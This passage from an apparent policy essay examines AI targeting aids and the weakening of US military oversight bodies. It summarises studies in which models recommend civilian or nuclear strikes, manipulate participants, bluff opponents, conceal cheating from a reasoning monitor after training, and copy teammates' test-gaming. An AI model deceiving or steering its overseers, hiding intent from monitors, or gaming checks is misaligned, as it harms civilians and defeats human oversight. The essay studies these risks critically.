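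The software can leave out the photograph without any motive. It may never have received the photograph, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models cannot tell whether relevant context is missing. Or it may have received it but ranked it low. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared texts with summaries that models wrote of them. The summaries changed the framing, measured by shifts in sentiment, in 21.86% of cases, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in 5.94%. The texts were not intelligence reports, so the rates may differ in a headquarters. But an analyst who reads only the summary cannot tell when its tone differs from the original's.

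*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that the role assigned in a prompt affected which facts and reasoning models included in summaries of legal material, and which parties the summaries favoured. A military lawyer who uses a summary from a tool set up to serve the strike planners may therefore get the planners' version of the facts. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the lawyer may not know what role the prompt assigned.

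Decision-support systems also generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that the resulting framing effects can undermine careful judgment. The options a system offers, and how aggressive they are, depend heavily on its underlying model.

### What the models recommend

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each war, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy and de-escalation as well as strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets.

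The legal principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilian objects, and all three models violated it. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one plainly civilian target in 66.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. The civilian options included a refugee camp, a religious gathering and a hospital. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. Strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, were far more common, at roughly 15 to 17 per run for every model. Those strikes can be lawful, but someone must judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

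These numbers sound worse than they are. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns makes 252 actions per run, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only a little more than 1% of its actions. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

The most troubling result for a human check may be that models gradually chose strikes with higher casualty figures. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a figure averaged from three historical attacks. The mean for chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A commander would presumably refuse a proposal to strike a "civilian hospital", but a gradual rise is harder to notice because each day's proposals look much like the previous day's.

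*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat, not use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

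Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an officer who asks once gets an answer that depends partly on chance, with a short rationale attached. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese rather than English.

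Advice that changes when someone repeats the question is poor evidence of a hidden purpose. It looks more like noise mixed with a few stable leanings. For example, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a sound reading of North Korean strategy, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against. But noisy advice still influences whoever receives it, and a planner who wants a particular recommendation has a reason to keep asking.

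### Persuasion

Companies train language models partly on the preferences of human evaluators. Vaid (2026) notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that models trained this way tend to agree with their users. If evaluators sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to an unconvincing right one, training strengthens whatever made the wrong answer convincing. Agreeing with people is an easy way to please them. In a headquarters, such a model's assessments would lean towards what the commander already believes, and the commander would probably mistake this for good staff work.

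In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could change people's minds, rather than just agree with them. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

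Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. They always gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They measured how often the model tried to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeded.

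In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the instructions asked for them, and 8.8% still did when the model was given only the goal. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of other groups.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Results on finance were similar, except that the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held. On health, the model told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the other version or the cards, but the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and disparaging other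 groups was associated with more.

A filter that searched a military AI system's messages for threats and guilt trips would catch a lot of manipulation but might miss most of the system's influence on its overseers. Akbulut and colleagues cite a finding by Hackenburg and others that dense factual content was the main source of AI's persuasive power in politics, and a targeting brief consists entirely of such content.

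The study doesn't show that a model could talk an officer into a strike. Its measure of success counts honest persuasion along with manipulation, and the model's goal came from the prompt rather than from its training. The participants made choices about invented investment funds and food supplements. Success in one of the three subjects didn't predict success in another, and results in India often differed from those in the other two countries, so it would be rash to use any of these results to predict what would happen in a military headquarters.

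### Bluffing in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

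The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than its signal 70% of the time, and at high levels 60%. In one turn it signalled nuclear posturing but chose to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. Payne thinks Claude was building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high. The models also wrote detailed assessments of what their opponents believed and how far to trust them, an ability that deception requires.

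Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, which seems too strong because bluffing was to be expected in this game. The rules gave every player one box for what it declared and another for what it did, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it first appears. In the most striking example, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a devastating nuclear attack. But on that last turn it both signalled and chose an expanded nuclear campaign. The simulation's accident rule, which sometimes made actions more extreme than the player intended, turned that choice into all-out war. According to one appendix, players saw a rival's signal only on the following turn. If so, a false signal could build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't mislead anybody about the move it accompanied. Accidents can't explain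 Claude's pattern, however, because they affected only 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions.

The more basic limit is that the models were deceiving their enemies. They also wrote out their private reasons for the experimenter, often very frankly. An adviser is supposed to tell his own side how he plans to fool the enemy, so this behavior does not show that the models would deceive their overseers.

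In all 21 of Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. A planning tool with the same habit would never propose backing down. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one, by escalating much further. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, an evaluator who had watched only the games without deadlines would have certified the model as cautious. Twenty-one games are too few to say much about how often either behavior would occur, and newer models may behave differently.

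Vaid describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read the written reasoning of AI coding agents and detect when the agents were cheating on their tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. This would mislead a person reading the reasoning whether or not the concealment was deliberate. Whether to call it deliberate is partly a matter of definition, since training had favoured the concealment and no one knows whether anything like a plan lay behind it.

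### When one agent's cheating spreads

Armed forces could assign several AI agents to a task, perhaps with some preparing target files and others reviewing them. Vaid's own experiments suggest that testing each agent alone would not reliably predict how the group behaves. He gave agents programming problems in which correct code would fail one faulty test. The rules forbade tricks to pass that test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the fault.

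Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but the pattern held for every OpenAI model Vaid tested and for two small open models. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Telling agents what the system would accept acted as a kind of permission to cheat. Vaid told some solitary agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Among agents on teams who saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. A military organisation gives a similar instruction when it tells its software which fields must be complete before a target file moves forward, and some agents may learn to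 complete the fields without doing the underlying work.

Adding an AI reviewer helped less than one would hope. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. The rejected work still showed them a method that got past the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well unless the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, in which case 82% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 20% otherwise.

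It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. This suggests that starting new tasks with new agents would be a simple precaution. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't establish how agents would treat military intelligence. The agents were also cheating an automated test rather than trying to influence a person, though a person who relied on the test result would still be misled.

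A group of AI agents can also be a problem even when every agent follows its own rules. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that agents that each pass review can together defeat a lawful order to stop. They base this on a theoretical model and ran no experiment.

### Does this add up to steering?

The case that an AI system could steer human approval of military force has a short form:

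1. Overseers depend on the system's account of the situation.
2. The system can shape that account.
3. Overseers cannot check the account before they have to decide.
4. Therefore, the system can steer what they approve.

Commanders depend on the system's account to varying degrees, because they also have other sources, including pilots, intercepted messages, informants and allies. In a small operation, someone may have watched the building for a week. These sources can serve as a check on the system as long as they reach the commander by another route. If the same software collects, translates and ranks them, the commander may in effect be relying on a single source. Maven's single map is convenient because it merges these sources.

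The premise that the system can shape the account is the best supported, at least for steering without an aim. Summaries change the tone of the original, models have different leanings, and the wording of a question affects the answer. Persuasion experiments also support the premise, but less directly, because their participants had little at stake and no special knowledge.

Overseers have time to check in some operations. A staff that plans a strike over several days can send a drone to look again, but one with hundreds of targets to approve by evening mostly can't, and the earlier arithmetic on missed errors then applies. The argument that overseers cannot check in time is therefore strongest for large, fast campaigns, for which these systems are most attractive.

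Defenders of human review can point to evidence that trained military users don't simply believe what a screen tells them, starting with the West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a study that found strong algorithm aversion, or resistance to a machine's advice, in military decisions, especially where many civilians might be harmed. The study appears to be *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. If this finding is right, the picture of an officer approving whatever appears on the screen is badly wrong.

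Scepticism protects people only against what they can see, though. A wary officer can reject a target the system proposes but can't evaluate information the system leaves out. The same study found that explanations from the system reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This helps when the explanations are honest and complete, but when they aren't, they could overcome reasonable distrust as well as unreasonable distrust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but stated trust doesn't show whether an officer would catch a slanted briefing.

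An AI system could be either less or more persuasive in war than in the laboratory. Officers have expertise, colleagues who disagree with them and legal duties that a person choosing a sleep supplement lacks. But Gemini had only a short conversation to change people's minds, while a system in a headquarters might talk to the same staff every day for a year and build a record of being right most of the time. We can't tell from experiments that last a few minutes which difference matters more.

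An AI system can therefore steer its overseers without aiming to, wherever it supplies most of their information and they decide quickly. Concluding that it is trying to steer them requires a further premise, that it has a goal an honest account would frustrate. Someone might have built in such a goal, as with a secret loyalty, or it might have emerged by accident in training. The experiments on cheating make an accidental goal plausible, but they fall far short of showing an AI that aims to start a war.

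Steering without an aim and deliberate deception need different remedies. To find steering without an aim, testers can ask the same question many times, shuffle the options, change the country and compare models from different suppliers. A system that deceives deliberately could behave well throughout those tests. If Baker and colleagues' result holds more widely, penalising the system for suspicious reasoning may not help either, because training can remove the visible signs of cheating without stopping it.

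## How leaders can weaken or bypass the checks

A defence minister can reduce objections to AI-assisted strikes without changing the software. Ministers appoint and dismiss people, set budgets and deadlines, decide what is secret and choose how the organisation is structured. These powers are lawful, governments need them, and most uses of them don't involve silencing anyone, but a minister can also use each one to defeat a check.

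| Power | Ordinary reform | Subversion of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | A new government appoints a lawyer who shares its policies and is free to object. | It dismisses a lawyer for objecting, and the successor knows why. |
| Cutting staff or money | An office merges duplicate posts and still examines every important weapon. | The office keeps its legal duties but has too few people to carry them out. |
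| Redefining what a check covers | Testers drop a cancelled weapon from their list. | Officials relabel a weapon so that it falls outside every list. |
| Classifying evidence | Officials hide a weakness from enemies but show cleared legislators the file. | They hide the file from the people who might object. |
| Shortening deadlines | A reviewer who runs out of time can hold the weapon back. | The weapon goes ahead when time runs out, reviewed or not. |
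| Routing decisions around a check | Urgent cases go to a faster body that can still refuse. | They go to people who all answer to whoever wants approval. |

Motives rarely show which column a change belongs in, since a minister who wants to save money and one who wants to get rid of an office may sign the same order. A more useful test is whether anyone independent still has the power and the information to refuse after the change. These terms mean what they did for the analyst reviewing a target, except that a refusal also counts if it reaches someone else who can stop the decision.

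The test works best on one decision at a time, such as whether to field a particular drone. The person who can say no after a reform need not be the one who could before it. If a ministry closes an inspection office but legislators can still see the records and withhold the money, the check has moved to the legislature. The test doesn't measure whether a reform is wise or whether the minister behind it means well.

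Many examples come from the United States in 2025 and 2026. In less than two years, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used nearly every power in the table, and he usually gave reasons.

### The military's lawyers

In February 2025 Hegseth fired the judge advocates general, or top uniformed lawyers, of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, and *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reports that the admiral filling in for him stayed, though some accounts list three firings.

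Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes Hegseth as wanting no "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also said he wanted sound constitutional advice and the best possible lawyers. Some former military lawyers defended his right to choose his own lawyers. Charles Dunlap, once the Air Force's deputy top lawyer, wrote that an administration may have leaders who will carry out its policies, as long as those policies are legal. An older complaint also lay behind the firings. David French, a former army lawyer, argued in 2015 that restrictive rules had moved combat decisions from experienced soldiers to much less experienced lawyers. In 2021 Charles Pede, a former top army lawyer, warned that twenty years of fighting terrorists under tight rules had opened a gap between what the law of war requires and what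 policy required.

These are respectable reasons for wanting different advice, but they are less convincing because Hegseth pointed to no bad advice from the two men he fired. As French himself noted in 2025, dismissing lawyers doesn't change the rules but can make the advice worse.

Even before the firings, legal advisers could only persuade commanders, so they lost no formal power. Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles already kept lawyers in tactical units from serving as a safeguard. But the firings could make lawyers less willing to object and commanders less willing to listen. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, thinks commanders now have a reason to stop listening.

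In March 2026 Hegseth complained that legal offices had "grown bloated, duplicative", as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported, and ordered the services to divide the work between uniformed and civilian lawyers. The order was milder than its publicity. His memorandum, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, 2026), leaves military operations and the law of armed conflict with the uniformed lawyers and requires every recommendation to preserve those lawyers' independence under the law. If the services follow the text, this is ordinary reform and might even free lawyers for targeting work.

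The memo also reopens the question of the top lawyers' rank. They gained a third star after the detainee abuse scandals of the 2000s, during which their warnings had failed to reach senior leaders, but Hegseth said in 2025 that they would drop back to two. Under the memo, a top lawyer can be considered for three stars if the civilian head of the service recommends it. That could restore access to senior meetings, but it also makes the third star depend on the recommendation of someone the lawyer may need to contradict.

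Other changes are harder to defend. According to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), Hegseth gutted a panel that Congress had created to oversee the military's legal community. In May 2026 he set up his own panel, which the department's general counsel convenes and which reports to Hegseth. The administration also approved lending more than 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which seems inconsistent with Hegseth's complaint that military lawyers have to do civilian work.

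Lepper told Defense One that serving military lawyers tell him nobody asks for their views on the legal opinions behind the Iran war and the strikes on boats in the Caribbean. Lawyers elsewhere in the executive branch write the opinions, and military lawyers implement them. If he is right, this clearly bypasses the military lawyers, but the evidence is thin because it is one critic's account of private conversations.

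### Inspectors general and civilian-harm offices

An inspector general investigates a department from within and reports both to its head and to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. He gave neither, so Congress did not get the time to object that the rule is meant to provide. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

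The Pentagon's inspector general's office has continued to publish unwelcome findings since the dismissal. In December 2025, under an acting head, it found that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his own phone. In November 2026, it again recorded a failed audit, though an official said that most of the department's units had passed for the first time (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*). Neither finding shows whether the office's staff would now open an investigation that the president strongly opposed.

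The civilian-harm offices have less protection. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon drew up a plan to prevent such mistakes and hired specialists to carry it out. Congress wrote one of the new offices, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. From early 2025, Hegseth's department moved to dismantle the centre and the related policy office. Hegseth has long argued that restrictive rules endanger American troops, and a commander could reasonably say that avoiding civilian deaths is every officer's job and needs no separate staff.

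But the specialists were valuable because they had time, which targeting staff lacked, to ask whether an old list still described a building correctly. Nobody answered that question in time at Minab. Officials later cited staff cuts as one cause of that strike, though these particular specialists might not have caught the error. The remaining staff have less time to ask such questions because they have a target list to get through.

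### Fewer testers, more to test

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. The office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. It is the check on military AI most likely to discover before a war that a program mistakes bakeries for arms depots.

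On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Delay is a serious concern, since troops who wait an extra year for a working drone defence may die without it. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding, but feared they would weaken independent oversight.

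A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), co-signed by Representative Donald Norcross, cites the same review for a fall in staff from 126 to 30, so the size of the cut depends on who is counted. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

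On the lower staffing figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, nearly six at the lowest point and just under four after the partial recovery. If the list had stayed at its old length, the last figure would still be nearly six. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes left the list for routine reasons, such as cancellation or merger, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. An office that loses two-thirds of its posts has an obvious reason to decide that more often.

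The recovery was also uneven. By January 2026 the cyber assessment team had 9 of its former 10 posts, but the land weapons team had 5 of 19 and the aircraft team had 6 of 14.

GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that the end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. According to the Warren letter, which cites the audit, the office's senior deputies had given it more equal standing with the generals and admirals who run weapons programmes. Hegseth's order eliminated those deputies, and a junior tester will find it harder to tell an admiral that his missile doesn't work.

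The law still requires realistic testing of the largest weapons, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's work as rigorous and independent. Carroll Quade, who signed the report, was still only performing the director's duties ten months after Hegseth appointed him in the memo that cut the office's staff.

Coverage is much thinner for weapons on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that in 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to watch such programmes. By February 2026 its list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the pathway. Testers told GAO they feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid testing requirements, and thin coverage could make it attractive for that purpose. Their fear doesn't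 show that any service has done so, and coverage may have been poor before the cuts.

Congress had already objected to the cuts. Its 2026 defence law requires the department to request enough money for the director to do the job. The next request, in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), was $112.4 million, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million enacted for 2026. In the same budget, the Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million, according to WRTV's *Pentagon's 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. That is about $490 for the group for every dollar of independent testing. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because the armed services run and pay for many tests, but those testers work for the organisations that want the weapons.

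Congress can refuse the cut. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft bill would give the office the extra duty of confirming that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It is hard to see how the office could do this with a third of the money.

### Taking the test reports offline

By the end of July 2026 the testing office had removed its public annual reports from its website. Viewing the collection now requires a Defense Department identity card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

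This argument is stronger than it would have been a few years ago, because a model can now read four decades of test reports in minutes and notice, say, that three different aircraft share a faulty component. But many of the reports had been public for years, and any competent intelligence service would have copies. The removal was also incomplete. POGO, a watchdog group that republished the files, found that the department had removed only the links and that the files were still on its site on 17 August.

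This kind of secrecy doesn't necessarily stop Congress from acting as a check, because the law requires the director to give it an unclassified version of any report. The secrecy most affects outside experts and journalists, who have no power to stop a weapon but often explain to legislators which parts of a report should worry them.

### One official for most drones

In June 2026 Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The 90-day deadline for rewriting Directive 3000.09 dates from the same month. While the order is in force, a review that misses its deadline is less likely to hold back a new system.

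Hegseth applied the same principle to drones on 29 June. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts one director in charge of most smaller drones, robotic boats and ground vehicles, and the software for autonomy and swarming. Hegseth argues that adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. Making one person accountable is also appealing because several services have bought incompatible drones.

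Suppose an engineer discovers that a new swarm sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks. The director who is buying the swarm also sets its safety certification standards, oversees its operational tests and determines whether it is ready for mass production. The director decides whether the engineer's finding is classified and leads any discussion of the swarm with Congress, and other parts of the department must coordinate with the director before they talk to Congress about it. The memo does not forbid the engineer to object, but nearly every way to raise the objection goes through the director's office, which is under orders that "speed of execution is paramount".

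The memo does limit the director's power. The director can halt the fielding of any system, but has no authority over the use of forces in operations and needs the general counsel's approval to choose legal counsel. The secretary or deputy secretary can give the decision on a particular programme to someone else. These provisions are sensible, but the people who can overrule the director want the drones quickly.

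So an independent refusal has to come from the testing office or Congress. The director's powers over testing don't cancel the testing office's legal role. But the memo excludes the largest existing programmes, the ones the office most clearly has to oversee. GAO asked whether Congress should spell out the office's duty to cover smaller ones. Until Congress does, a cheap drone with new targeting software could reach the troops without any independent tester checking it. Congress could still cut off the money, but it would rely mainly on the buyer's account of how the tests went. Of all the American changes, this one comes closest to failing the test.

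### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command for drones and robots. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the aim is to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and train people. Congress gave Special Operations Command its own buying powers in the 1980s, which is a respectable precedent.

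A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. A 30 November memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets a 31 December deadline for conferring with Congress about the command's authorities. The choice of commander is due to reach Trump by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

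That line can be read innocently, since secretaries routinely delegate powers and the word "available" limits this delegation to powers Hegseth already has. It could also mean that most of the command will go ahead even if Congress rejects it. The memo doesn't show which reading is right. Hegseth's response would show it if Congress refused, or agreed only on condition that independent testers approve the weapons.

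For now, Congress has leverage over Hegseth's new autonomous command. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. The Senate committee's defence bill also proposes a robotics command, so the dispute is likely to be over the command's terms rather than whether it should exist. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a cruder tool, Senate provisions that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

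The drone director buys weapons but can't send them into battle. The Senate's version of the command would cover training, doctrine and operational use. If the command also had buying powers like those of a military service, a single headquarters could choose a weapon, write the rules for using it and use it, which would give its commander a strong reason to judge the weapon favorably.

### China, Germany and what counts as a check

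China's constitution gives nobody the right to refuse the leader's orders. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party before the state. Party committees share command of military units, and a political commissar works alongside each senior commander. Xi Jinping heads both the party and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The national legislature can legally remove the commission's chairman, but it takes direction from the party he leads.

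A commissar can check a general by reporting reckless conduct or helping to block an order that the party wouldn't want. He isn't a check on Xi, and the post wasn't designed to be one. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's most senior general, and the army's newspaper accused him of undermining the chairman's authority. In China, removing an officer on that ground enforces the constitutional order, though in many democracies it would look like an attack on a check. If Xi replaced every officer who doubted an AI targeting system, he might lose good advice, but he wouldn't be subverting an independent veto, because none exists.

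Democracies also differ in who can block military action. Since a constitutional court ruling in 1994, German governments have needed parliament's approval to send armed forces into combat abroad, so a chancellor who launched drones without a vote would be bypassing a central check. American presidents have often ordered strikes without a vote in Congress and argued that the constitution allows it. The test therefore has to start with who had the right to say no in that country. If nobody did, the test shows that a check is missing, which may be worse than a damaged check but isn't evidence that anyone recently subverted one.

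### The case for letting elected leaders decide

Defenders of the American changes have a good argument from democracy. Voters chose the president and the Senate confirmed his defence secretary, but nobody elected the testers, lawyers or inspectors. The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong about war. If officials can block any policy they dislike, they govern without having won an election, which is especially dangerous in a military. A general who ignores a president, even for good reasons, sets a precedent that others can abuse. Officials also tend to err towards delay, because people notice a weapon that fails more than one that arrives too late.

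Much of this is right, and it rules out giving unelected experts a final veto over every use of military AI. But it is a weaker argument for removing the checks, because elected legislators created most of them. The Senate backed the testing office by 91 votes to 5, and Congress wrote the rules for dismissing inspectors general. A secretary who withholds resources from an office that the law requires is putting one elected branch's wishes above another's.

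Most of these officials never had a veto. The secretary can buy a drone even after a tester reports that it confuses ambulances with trucks, and a commander can, at some personal risk, go ahead with a strike that a lawyer has advised is unlawful. An elected leader can still make wrong decisions under these checks, but he can't hide them from other elected officials, and it is difficult to see why winning an election should entitle him to do so.

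Independent oversight is weaker when the legislature doesn't want to know what the tests found. If the president's party controls Congress and its members prefer not to read the test reports, people outside the executive branch have the power and the information to act but don't use them. No statute can fix that. Voters can at the next election, but only if someone has told them about the findings, such as how a drone treats ambulances.

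## What is lost when machines replace soldiers who could refuse

A defence minister who has replaced the lawyers and cut the number of testers still needs soldiers to carry out his orders. Soldiers can refuse, and sometimes the law obliges them to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) teaches them that a superior's order is no defence to a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. Their loyalty to their state and its laws comes before their loyalty to a superior.

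Many countries limit this duty to manifestly unlawful orders, which a person of ordinary sense would recognise at once as criminal. An order to shoot an unarmed bystander qualifies, but an order to hit a building that might be a weapons store usually doesn't, and the army expects a soldier with doubts to obey it. The narrow rule is sensible, because an army couldn't fight if every private reviewed every order. But a leader can do a lot of damage with orders that look lawful. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) points out that American doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

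Refusing is also risky. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy officer, appeared in a video urging troops not to follow illegal orders. Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026) reports that Hegseth threatened him with a court-martial and later with demotion and a cut in his retirement pay. Kelly merely restated the law, and a serving captain has much less protection than a senator. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers must be able to challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

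### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha Group, an elite commando unit, to storm the building. Its officers looked at the site, concluded that an assault would kill a great many people, and refused. The attack never took place, and the coup collapsed within a day. Participants have since disagreed about who refused first and whether anyone gave a final order.

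Soldiers in South Korea resisted more quietly in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The general in charge of the special forces there later testified that Yoon told him to break in and drag the lawmakers out. Soldiers smashed windows and entered the building, but they moved slowly and never removed the lawmakers, 190 of whom voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

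At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed Vietnamese villagers. A court-martial rejected Lieutenant William Calley's defence that he had followed orders. Several of his men had refused to shoot, but the killing continued. It stopped only after Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and reported the massacre to his superiors. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The Communist Party imprisoned him, and other officers led his army into the city.

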